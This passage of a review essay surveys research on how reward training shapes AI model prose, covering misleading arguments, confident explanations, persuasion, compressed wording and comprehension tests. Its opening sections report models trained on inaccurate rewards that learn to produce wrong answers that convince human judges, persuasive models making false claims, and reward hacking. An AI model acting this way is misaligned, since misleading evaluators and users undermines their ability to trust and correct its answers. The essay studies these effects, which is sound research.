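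The comparison with a hurried rater is partly fair. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, even though they were told to look facts up. Someone who rates the two ramipril answers without the NHS guidance is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage. But even a hurried rater can check the occasional quotation, and Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the earlier work that Wen and colleagues cite had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

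The defence of the shortened passages is weaker, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to hide text from the model that has to answer questions about it. Developers who wanted correct answers would try to give the model the full passage, even if their software shortened it by default.

### How much of the finding survives

The human verdicts are still valid. Fooling a reward model is common, and people can often notice it easily. Here, training had fitted the arguments to a reward model that couldn't see the passage, but they also misled people who had three minutes to consult it.

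As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the true answers and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and wrong answers misled people far less often than after training on the substitute rewards. So the misleading came mainly from rewards that did not separate correct answers from wrong ones, which fits both sides' accounts. The two sides still disagree about how often developers use rewards this inaccurate.

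In the reading task, the control did not produce good explanations either. It rewarded the right choice and ignored the argument, which removed the incentive to mislead but gave the model no incentive to explain. The arguments were so unconvincing that judges tended to answer that they weren't sure.

The reading experiment is therefore poor evidence that standard RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, and it can't show how large any such effect is. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead. The programming experiment is better evidence, since most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward resembled what the judges did. But it used ten judges and a deliberately weak check. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), who include Fluri, later argued more broadly that many studies of misaligned models need stronger evidence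 before they can support critical safety decisions.

The model from the corrected run still got 28% of the questions wrong, and those answers may have been more convincing than its errors before training. Suppose, pessimistically, that people would accept its wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues measured, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. Out of 100 answers, they would accept about 24 wrong ones before the corrected training (51 wrong × 0.467) and about 20 after it (28 wrong × 0.702). Users would be misled less often overall, but any given error would be harder for them to catch, which measuring accuracy alone would not show.

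### What a model's wording tells the reader

The judges in the reading task could check answers against a passage. People who ask a chatbot about physics or medicine often have only the answer, so they have to guess from its wording how far to trust it. Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see.

Steyvers and colleagues measured a language model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer as the probability it gave to the letter it chose from A, B, C and D. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". The study's 301 participants saw the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They judged answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2.

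One of their two measures is the expected calibration error. It groups answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in ten answers, of which six are right, and 50% confident in ten others, of which five are right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15.

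The other measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. When the confidence ratings come from readers, the AUC measures how checkable the answers are.

The participants' calibration error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. Their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, while the models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, most of which did not reach the participants.

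The choice of questions explains some of the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that spanned the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right had some reason to guess higher. This doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends only on how participants rank the answers, not on how high their estimates are.

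Other participants saw explanations that the models had written to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure, at three different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words. Readers were more confident when the wording was surer, and also when the explanation was longer, regardless of its content. But longer explanations didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the versions with no reasons, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

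Since readers do respond to hedges, a model could help them by matching its hedges to its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by reanalysing existing judgements, keeping only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved. They did not test this on new readers, but other researchers have trained models to improve a listener's calibration.

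Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after reading GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's explanations. They mostly copied the model, choosing its answer 82% of the time across these experiments. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases. With GPT-3.5's help they got 51% right, close to the model's own 52%, but because they copied so often, this score doesn't show comprehension.

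One of the questions shows how a reader can have the right answer, with suitable confidence in it, and still learn something false. A moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the question is what the two carts have in common immediately afterwards. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. The reason given in the short explanation written to sound sure was that "velocity is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions", but the quantity conserved here is momentum, not velocity. The long explanation written to sound unsure suggested that the two carts might be moving in different directions, even though they were stuck together. A reader of the confident version who gave the answer a 95% chance of being right would have been well calibrated, but might then have got the next question about collisions wrong.

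Steyvers and colleagues did not compare models before and after RLHF, so their results can't show that training caused the gap. The results do show that a longer, more confident explanation can increase readers' trust without being more accurate. Raters' preferences for length and assertiveness push training toward such explanations.

### Rewarding belief change

RLHF trains models to win approval, so any effect on what people believe is a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues studied what happens when changing beliefs is the goal. Their three experiments included 76,977 UK adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of a political position. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between the people a model tried to persuade and a control group that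 had no persuasive conversation.

For one form of training, the researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model, based on GPT-4o, to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, the conversational model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the largest predicted shift. The researchers did not use the reward model to retrain the conversational models.

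With two Llama models, this selection increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The smaller model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With commercial models, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike to offer much choice. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. That had no detectable effect on persuasion, and accuracy rose by 4.89 points.

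Two other comparisons showed much larger losses of accuracy. Of the eight strategies that the researchers put in the models' instructions, arguing with facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the instructions said only to be as persuasive as possible. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed this strategy, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's further training, since the two versions are thought to be the same size. OpenAI's methods are not public, so nobody outside the company can say which part of the training was responsible.

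A language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it did not become more persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more opinion change, and false claims had no detectable extra effect after accounting for the total number of claims. Plausibly, a model pushed to produce more facts makes false claims because it doesn't have enough true ones.

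In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, opinions moved by an estimated 15.9 points, and conversations contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages over all conditions were 9.4 points, 5.6 claims and 16.0%. A participant in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore met roughly seven false claims instead of one, but also about 15 accurate claims instead of five. That participant may well have learned more facts, along with more errors. The opinion ratings don't show whether this happened, because a person may change position after remembering ten of the claims or none of them. A lasting change in opinion doesn't show it either. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift, which they could have done after forgetting the reasons for it.

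Later work has extended these results, again by measuring attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary crowdworkers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

Persuasion can also bring people closer to the truth. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) report an experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held a misconception about economic policy. A short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reduced the misconception, but the reduction was 28% smaller when participants first read a message that the model was biased against their political party. Because the effect depended partly on what people thought of the source, a developer who rewarded a model for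 correcting beliefs would partly be rewarding it for seeming impartial, and a model can seem more impartial without explaining the economics any better.

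## How training for correct, short answers makes prose harder to read

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) leaves people's reactions out of the reward, so a model gains nothing by sounding warm, confident or impartial, or by being clear. Many developers also penalize length, so clear wording can score worse than obscure wording when it is longer.

Suppose a program checks answers to the ramipril question for four facts: the patient should continue, three illnesses may call for a pause, the doctor decides on the pause, and dehydration puts the kidneys at risk. The plain ramipril answer contains all four in 53 words. This invented one contains them in 23:

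> Keep taking it. Vomiting, severe diarrhoea or fever triggers a doctor-gated tablet pause until you can eat and drink: ramipril bites dehydrated kidneys.

If a correct answer earns 1 point and loses 0.01 for each word, the plain answer scores 0.47 and the compressed one 0.77. A nurse could follow the compressed answer, but a patient would have to work out that "doctor-gated" means they should ring the doctor. No rater is involved who could mark the answer down for this.

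### Penalties on length

Developers have sound reasons for penalising length. Long reasoning takes time and money to produce, and outputs can grow without getting better. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compares training with and without a length penalty. Without one, the reasoning stayed about the same length while the answers rapidly got longer, which the paper attributes to reward hacking.

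The simplest penalty is truncation, which cuts the model off at a fixed limit. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe from NVIDIA, used truncation to shorten output by over 70% while beating the accuracy of earlier methods. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) raises the reward for a correct answer if it is shorter than the average of the other correct answers to the same question, and lowers it if it is longer.

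*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises only outputs that come close to the maximum length. It reduces the penalty for correct answers to hard problems by multiplying it by $s^{\gamma}$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that solve the problem. With $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer to a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time gets a quarter of the usual penalty. The formula has no term for how hard the answer is to read.

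Penalties like these count the whole output, and most of a reasoning model's output is the reasoning before the reply. But the same network writes both, so terse habits could carry over into the reply. A post on the blog slhck.info (2026) gives one user's impression that, in documents Anthropic's Claude had edited, it was "almost like its reasoning tokens spilled over" into the text for the user.

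People writing for other people face a different pressure. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and process language, measure the information in a word by how surprising it is, so a word with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. According to the hypothesis of uniform information density, speakers spread information evenly to avoid overloading their listeners, partly by adding optional words.

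The "that" in "knew that the answer was wrong" is one of these optional words. Suppose a clause follows "knew" one time in four, which is 2 bits of information, and such a clause begins with "the" one time in eight, which is 3 bits. With "that", the reader gets 2 bits at "that" and 3 at "the". Without it, all 5 arrive at "the". The reader may also take "the answer" as the object of "knew" and have to revise that reading at "was". Levy and Jaeger reported in 2007 that people are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. A length penalty is the same for "that" whether or not the reader needs it.

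### Fourteen models and six difficult features

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for signs of compression in current models' prose. They counted features that earlier research had linked to slow or effortful reading.

| Feature | Example from a model | Why it may slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Readers spend longer on words they could not predict |
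| Long dependencies (distances between related words) | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | The reader has to hold "cat" in memory for seven words before its verb |
| Object relative clauses without "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks where the clause begins |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
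| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | The reader may first take the word for a noun |
| Lifeless subjects with verbs for living things | "this asymmetry bites" | Readers use the difference between living and lifeless things to work out a sentence's structure |

Programmers call a failing test "red", so the first example means every test failed on the old code. Most of these features can save tokens. For example, "bites" is shorter than "causes a problem", and "calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar".

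The study covered 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier when the researchers collected the text: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), and two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models: two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and three versions of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 (a base model, one trained to follow instructions, and a reasoning model called Think).

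Twelve of the models chatted about ten everyday topics, such as renting versus buying a home, usually for 12 replies. The nine larger models also looked for bugs in five real software projects, fixed them and answered questions about the fixes. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user in both tasks. All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments. Clark and colleagues analysed only the last reply to each message and removed blocks of code, so their results concern prose that a user would read.

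### Comparisons with people and with translated text

The researchers compared the chats with film and television subtitles, and the coding replies with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Their third sample of human writing was 2,934 high-scoring essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12. They adjusted dependency lengths for sentence length, since longer sentences leave room for longer dependencies.

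In conversation, most of the nine larger models used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more object relatives without "that" than people did. But the human comparison was film dialogue, which is a poor match for advice about mortgages and probably contains fewer noun stacks than a knowledgeable friend would use.

All nine models also used rare word sequences, and paired lifeless subjects with verbs for living things, more often than people did. The human figures for both features come only from the school essays, because Clark and colleagues did not count the unusual subjects in the subtitles or StackExchange posts and had used both collections to define which word sequences were rare. A model may produce rarer word pairs than a fourteen-year-old because it has a larger vocabulary. However, the researchers did not correct the pupils' spelling mistakes, which if anything should have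 made the pupils' word pairs look rarer.

A second comparison is between each model's original text and a version in which a program translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English. "Calendar it", for instance, might come back as "put it on your calendar". If a feature is less common after translation, the model was using it where another wording was available.

For almost all of the nine larger models, rare word sequences became less common in all three settings. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that" largely followed the same pattern. Object relatives with "that" were more common in the translations than in the originals, so the models seem to have been leaving out the optional "that" rather than using more object relatives.

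Translation changed the essays less than the chats and coding replies. The essays' dependencies stayed the same length or got slightly longer, and stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models. Each essay was a single reply to one prompt, and Clark and colleagues speculate that long exchanges require more compression.

Among the smaller models, translation had only a slight effect on the two Llama models and the base version of Olmo, but it affected Olmo Think as much as it did the frontier models. The effects grew from Olmo's base version to its instruction-following version to Think. Size can't explain this, because all three have seven billion parameters. The pattern fits the idea that training for reasoning changes a model's prose, but it comes from a single family of models whose versions differ in more than one way.

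Earlier studies that Clark and colleagues cite found that translation programs favour common forms and strip out an author's style, so a human essay full of striking phrases would probably lose some of them in Japanese too. A loss of rare phrases shows that the original wording was unusual, but not that it was hard to read or that the model chose it to save tokens. The differences between models are better evidence, because the same program translated every model's text. Translating human writing into Japanese and back in the same way would show how much change to expect.

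### Training a small model to save tokens

Clark and colleagues had no way to study a frontier model during its training, so they trained a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Given a man, some children and a book that he mails to them, it could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". Both are correct, and the first is one token shorter. The reward was

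$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\,f(y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct sentence and 0 otherwise, $f$ is 1 if the output is a single properly formatted sentence and 0 otherwise, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token.

For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), made answers more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it. Suppose all 16 answers are correct, and half have 7 tokens and half have 8. At $\lambda = 0.03$, the shorter answers score 0.79, which is 0.015 above the average, and the longer ones score 0.76, which is 0.015 below it. Every answer gets the same credit for correctness, so the model can learn only from the difference in length.

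The KL penalty limits this shift toward shorter sentences, which would otherwise be limited only by the length of training. A correct sentence that is $\Delta$ tokens shorter than another correct one receives $\lambda\Delta$ more reward, so at the optimum, training has multiplied its odds relative to the longer one by $e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$. At the study's $\beta$ of 0.04, saving one token multiplies the odds by about 1.3 when $\lambda$ is 0.01, by 2.1 when it is 0.03 and by 12 when it is 0.1.

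The researchers trained the model with four values of $\lambda$, including 0, with and without the KL penalty, and repeated each combination three times. They then tested it on new sentences, including constructions absent from training.

| Construction | Short and long forms | Did the length penalty favour the short form? |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects (trained) | gave his wife a gift / gave a gift to his wife | Yes |
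| Object relative (trained) | the book the professor wrote / the book that the professor wrote | Yes |
| Clause after a verb (trained) | knew the answer was wrong / knew that the answer was wrong | Yes |
| Other uses of "that" (near transfer) | was sure the door was locked / was sure that the door was locked | Yes |
| Possessive (far transfer) | the old house's roof / the roof of the old house | Only without the KL penalty |
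| "All of" (far transfer) | all the cookies / all of the cookies | No, the starting model already nearly always used the short form |
| Passive (far transfer) | a falling branch hit it / it was hit by a falling branch | No |
| Purpose (far transfer) | left early to catch the train / left early in order to catch the train | No |

With the KL penalty, the model's preference for short forms rose gradually as the length penalty $\lambda$ increased. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model choose the short form almost always. It dropped "that" more than 98% of the time in both trained constructions where the word was optional, whereas people's choices vary with context. With neither penalty, some runs always used the short form and others never did. Removing the KL penalty could therefore be enough to make the model rigid, and the length penalty determined which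 form it settled on. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models drop the KL penalty, so the condition with the strongest effect is realistic.

Without being told to write tersely, the model learned to drop "that" in phrases it had not practised. But the habit did not spread far. The model's choices did not change in passive and purpose constructions, even though the shorter forms would have saved two tokens, twice as much as in most of the other constructions.

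The short forms in this experiment aren't especially hard to read, either. "Left early to catch the train" is at least as easy as the longer version. The model stopped choosing between forms by context, as people do. It also had to reproduce every phrase from the description word for word, so it couldn't stack nouns or turn one into a verb. The idea that pressure for brevity produced "verified red" in a much larger model is still a guess.

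### Hard to read, or only tiresome?

No readers took part in either experiment. Clark and colleagues infer difficulty from earlier research on reading, and some of their examples don't look difficult. They link the difficulty of nouns used as verbs to ad hoc uses like "calendar it", but their examples also include "mirrors", which most adults know as a verb. Another example, the noun stack "brokerage money market funds", contains "money market funds", the ordinary name of a financial product. The researchers acknowledge that common kinds of object relatives cause less trouble, and few readers will stumble over "the job you hate". A reader who does slow down may still understand the sentence.

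People may also complain about AI prose because they are tired of it, not because it confuses them. In the blog post *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) objects to Claude's "short punchy sentences" and to phrase patterns that now turn up everywhere. Short sentences are usually easy to parse. cmart considers whether raters' choices during RLHF taught Claude this style, but doubts it because centuries of readers choosing what to read did not push human authors towards it.

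*AI Tells* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, compared articles by people and by ten models on 9,974 matched topics and counted the words, phrases and patterns that each model used at least twice as often as people did. According to Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026), Graphite found 2,666 of these in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5, only 4% fewer. Graphite's score for "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement, was 37% lower for Opus 5.5.

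The evidence doesn't quite show whether readers objected mainly to repetition or to difficulty. They should have noticed little difference between the two models if the main complaint was repetition, and more if it was difficulty. But the em-dash, probably the best-known mannerism, almost disappeared from Opus 5.5, so readers who were merely irritated also had reason to be pleased. The count of distinct mannerisms also doesn't reflect how annoying each one is, and Graphite had Opus 5 itself judge how mannered the prose was.

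Unfamiliar vocabulary may explain some of the difficulty. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, built a translator for "Claudish", some users' name for the style of coding agents. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, he says that Claude takes terms such as "load-bearing" and "gated on" from several technical fields and uses them to describe complicated relationships in very few words. Deng finds that people new to coding agents struggle with this style, while those who know it can understand it immediately. If so, newcomers would do badly on a comprehension test and regular users would do well, even though regular users have had more time to tire of the phrases.

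Counting words or constructions would miss some failures. According to slhck.info, when Claude revises a document, it may write the new text as a rebuttal of a claim the reader never saw. The reader then doesn't know what the argument is about, even if every sentence is short and grammatical.

### What developers say about clear writing

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and presented clearer writing as one of its improvements. According to *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026), the company said that communication had been a concern for users of Opus 5. An early tester, an engineer at the financial company Ramp, had been frustrated by "verbose, hard-to-follow output" from frontier models in general. A length penalty might explain why output is hard to follow, but not why it is verbose.

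Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for software developers, says that the model plainly explains its code changes, what it did, what it found and what it needs from the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) says that this cheaper model writes more clearly than the previous generation. These statements don't explain how the company trained the models to do this. Gregory Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, told Franzen that developers probably have tests for particular mannerisms, but called this a guess.

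Counts by Clark and colleagues support Anthropic's claim about Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, which covered seven measures of difficult wording in chat, coding and essays. In eight of the comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The measures are related, and the sample was only ten chats and five coding sessions per model, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

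Opus 5.5 also tends to finish the same task with fewer tokens than Opus 5, according to Anthropic. Some of that reduction comes from taking fewer steps, so its sentences may not be shorter. Still, Anthropic reduced both token use and difficult wording in one release, so using fewer tokens need not make prose harder to read.

Developers could also reward clear wording directly. Clark and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal by Li and Xu to use uniform information density, which is how evenly a text spreads its information, as a measure in preference training. This could encourage a model to keep an optional "that" where it helps the reader. It would not help a patient who isn't told what to do about vomiting, because an answer with that omission can still spread its information evenly.

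Customers' remarks are weaker evidence than the counts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes a customer who found Opus 5's responses "clearer and more concise" when comparing it with Opus 4.8. An early tester of Opus 5.5 later called its writing easier to follow than Opus 5's. Both may be right, since each compared a new model with an older one, but neither had to answer questions about what the model had written.

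## Testing comprehension and comparing it with ratings

A tester could have checked whether Anthropic's customers understood the model's message about the code by hiding it, asking them what had changed and why, and then asking how the program would handle an input the message hadn't mentioned. Such a test takes minutes, whereas a rating takes seconds, and every kind of test misses some aspect of comprehension.

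### Five ways to test a reader

Asking the same questions before and after reading separates what an answer taught from what the reader already knew. A nurse might get 5 out of 6 questions about ramipril right without reading anything, which leaves room to improve by only one. The normalised gain divides the improvement by the room available:

$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}}$$

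Here, pre and post are the shares of questions answered correctly before and after reading. The physicist Richard Hake popularised the measure in 1998 by surveying the mechanics tests of about six thousand students. A patient who goes from 2 to 5 correct answers out of 6 has a pre of 0.33 and a post of 0.83. Their $g$ is 0.50/0.67, or 0.75, because they learned three of the four answers they had left to learn.

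On average, guessing does little to distort this measure. The formula is equivalent to $1 - (1-\text{post})/(1-\text{pre})$, which compares the share of wrong answers after reading with the share before. If each question has four options and readers guess whenever they don't know, guessing cuts both shares by a quarter on average, so their ratio stays the same. Luck still matters on a short test, where someone who guesses at all six questions has a 17% chance of getting at least three right.

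The measure is also unstable for readers who start near the top. A nurse who drops from 5 correct answers out of 6 to 4 has a gain of −1, and a patient who rises from 1 to 5 has a gain of 0.8. Their average gain is −0.1, even though their combined score rose from 6 correct answers to 9. Computing $g$ from the combined scores gives 0.5. Anyone who uses normalised gain as a result or a reward therefore needs to specify which average they use.

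People can also learn from the first test. For example, a patient who has just been asked which illnesses matter will look for a list of illnesses in the answer. Researchers can measure this effect by giving both tests to people who read an unrelated text in between.

Free recall avoids the hints that multiple-choice options give. Readers write down whatever they remember, which is closer to the patient's situation at home, but their answers are harder to mark. A quick method is to count the words that the reader's account shares with the text. This can score a patient who writes "if I'm drying out, phone the surgery before my pill", and has understood the plain ramipril answer, below one who recalls the exact words "severe diarrhoea or a high temperature" but has forgotten what to do about either. A person can mark for ideas instead, but this is slower and requires a list of the ideas that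 count.

A new case, such as the patient who can't drink after a mouth operation, gives the best evidence of a situation model. But a cautious patient who rings the doctor about everything will also get it right, even without understanding the text. So the test needs a second case, such as a sprained ankle, in which the correct decision is to take the tablet as usual. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because the patient may have misunderstood the text or may lack some outside fact that the case requires.

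For advice that people use weeks later, a delayed test is the most realistic but also the hardest to run. Some readers never come back, and others look the subject up in the meantime. If a patient fails after a month and wasn't also tested on the first day, the tester can't tell whether the patient forgot the advice or never understood it.

Software can record reading time without asking the reader anything, but reading time means very little on its own. A slow reader may be stuck on a term like "doctor-gated" or may be thinking over what the text says about kidneys, and a fast reader may have found the text clear or skipped half of it. Reading time is more useful alongside a test score, because if two answers teach equally well, the one that takes less time to read is better.

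### Readability formulas

A formula needs no reader at all. The best-known one, the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level, estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The compressed ramipril answer has 23 words, 2 sentences and 43 syllables, so it scores about 11. The plain answer scores about 8. The confident answer, which leaves out what to do when ill, scores just under 5. The formula correctly ranks the compressed answer as hardest, but a developer who rewarded low scores would train the model to drop the medical advice.

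Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that Flesch–Kincaid was the most popular readability measure in research on plain-language summaries. They compared it and seven other formulas with the reading-ease scores, from 1 to 5, that annotators had given 60 summaries of scientific papers. Experts wrote some of the summaries and GPT-3 wrote the others.

| Measure | Correlation with people's scores |
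|---|---|
| Dale–Chall | 0.37 |
| Coleman–Liau | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 |
| Flesch–Kincaid | 0.16 |
| Spache | 0.13 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |
| Five language models | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Six of the eight formulas correlated below 0.3. The ranking of the formulas is uncertain because, with 60 summaries, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.10 to 0.40. The summaries also covered only ten papers.

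Flesch–Kincaid can misjudge how hard a text is to read. A summary for children about making electricity from artificial leaves that jiggle in the wind scored 16.5, the level of a college graduate. A medical abstract about the build-up of glycochenodeoxycholic acid scored 10.0. The abstract mostly uses the abbreviation GCDC, which the formula treats as a short, easy word. Across ten collections of summaries, Flesch–Kincaid ranked computer-science abstracts for specialists as the second most readable, behind only the summaries for children.

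The language models did better than every formula. Cachola and colleagues tried three prompts and reported the results of the best one, which told the model to use its own judgement instead of a formula. The models' explanations of their scores included features that no formula counts, such as whether a text defined its terms or assumed expert knowledge.

However, this comparison also used ratings as its standard. The annotators reported how easy the summaries were to read, and nobody tested what they had learned. A language model that predicted those ratings perfectly would make it easier to estimate perceived understanding.

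### Signs of confusion in real conversations

Researchers can use chat logs to see what people did after reading an answer, without asking for their opinion. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health that US users of ChatGPT and Gemini had agreed to share. As signs of difficulty, they looked for users who repeated an earlier request or said that an answer had confused them.

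A program detected repetition by removing common words from each prompt and measuring how much the remaining words overlapped with those of every earlier prompt in the conversation. This method can count a new question as a repeat, for example when someone asks "Is it safe to take ramipril tablets with grapefruit juice in the morning?" and then asks the same about orange juice. For the second sign, the researchers trained a small language model on hand-labelled messages to recognise complaints such as "I don't get your answer".

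The odds of a repeated prompt fell by about a quarter for every 100 extra words in the preceding answer. Flesch Reading Ease scores had no significant relationship with repeated prompts, but answers rated easier to read by this measure preceded slightly more requests for clarification.

The clearest pattern involved vocabulary and length together. Wang and colleagues measured lexical diversity, which is high when a text goes a long way before it starts reusing its words. In short answers, more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated prompts. The advantage shrank as answers got longer, and in the finance conversations it disappeared at about 600 words. A logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a repeated prompt, can represent this with a product term:

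$$\text{log-odds} = \dots + b_D D + b_L L + b_{DL}\,D L$$

Here $D$ is diversity and $L$ is length in words, so one more unit of diversity changes the log-odds by $b_D + b_{DL}L$. The reported odds ratio of 0.99 for diversity implies that $b_D$ is about −0.01. For the effect to reach zero at 600 words, $b_{DL}$ must be about 0.000017. The advantage is then halved at 300 words, and at 900 words varied vocabulary is associated with more repetition. The researchers caution that the 600-word figure comes from their fitted model and shouldn't be read as a general limit.

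The health conversations showed the same interaction, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues interpret it as a "complexity budget", meaning that readers can cope with one demanding feature if the rest of the answer is undemanding. Another result fits this idea, but it appeared in the finance conversations and not the health ones. Longer answers preceded more requests for clarification when they were dense with content words, and fewer when they were not.

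These are correlations, and they could partly reflect what people were asking about. Conversations in which people wanted to learn about finance had about 2.6 times the odds of a request for clarification, and simple lookups had lower odds. The researchers adjusted for such goals, but only as accurately as a classifier could identify them. They did not adjust for the number of prompts in a conversation, although longer conversations have more opportunities for repeated prompting. After all adjustments, the odds of repeated prompting were still about four times as high in Gemini conversations as in ChatGPT conversations. Gemini may be harder to follow, or its users may have had different habits. With an unexplained difference this large, the small association with vocabulary could also have an unmeasured cause.

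Logs also don't show when a reader misunderstands without noticing. The patient who read the confident ramipril answer would thank the assistant and leave. A model trained to reduce repeated prompts and complaints would get the highest reward for that conversation, and might learn to give answers that raise no questions.

### Medical summaries with similar ratings

Few studies have measured liking and comprehension on the same texts. For the most useful one, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded anyone with medical training or graduate-level biology. The participants read plain-language summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts. Each abstract had one summary written by a person and six by GPT-4. Four of the six GPT-4 prompts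 each asked for a different quality, such as simplicity or faithfulness to the source, one asked for all four, and one didn't specify any.

Participants saw one version of a summary without knowing who or what had written it. They answered three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found. They also rated how simple and coherent the summary was. The summary then disappeared, and participants wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they saw it again next to the original abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was and whether it gave enough background.

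| Measure | GPT-4's summaries compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Three readability formulas | Easier |
| Ratings of simplicity, coherence, informativeness and faithfulness | No significant difference |
| Rating of background information | Lower for one of the six versions, otherwise no significant difference |
| Multiple-choice questions | Fewer correct answers |
| Free recall | No significant difference |

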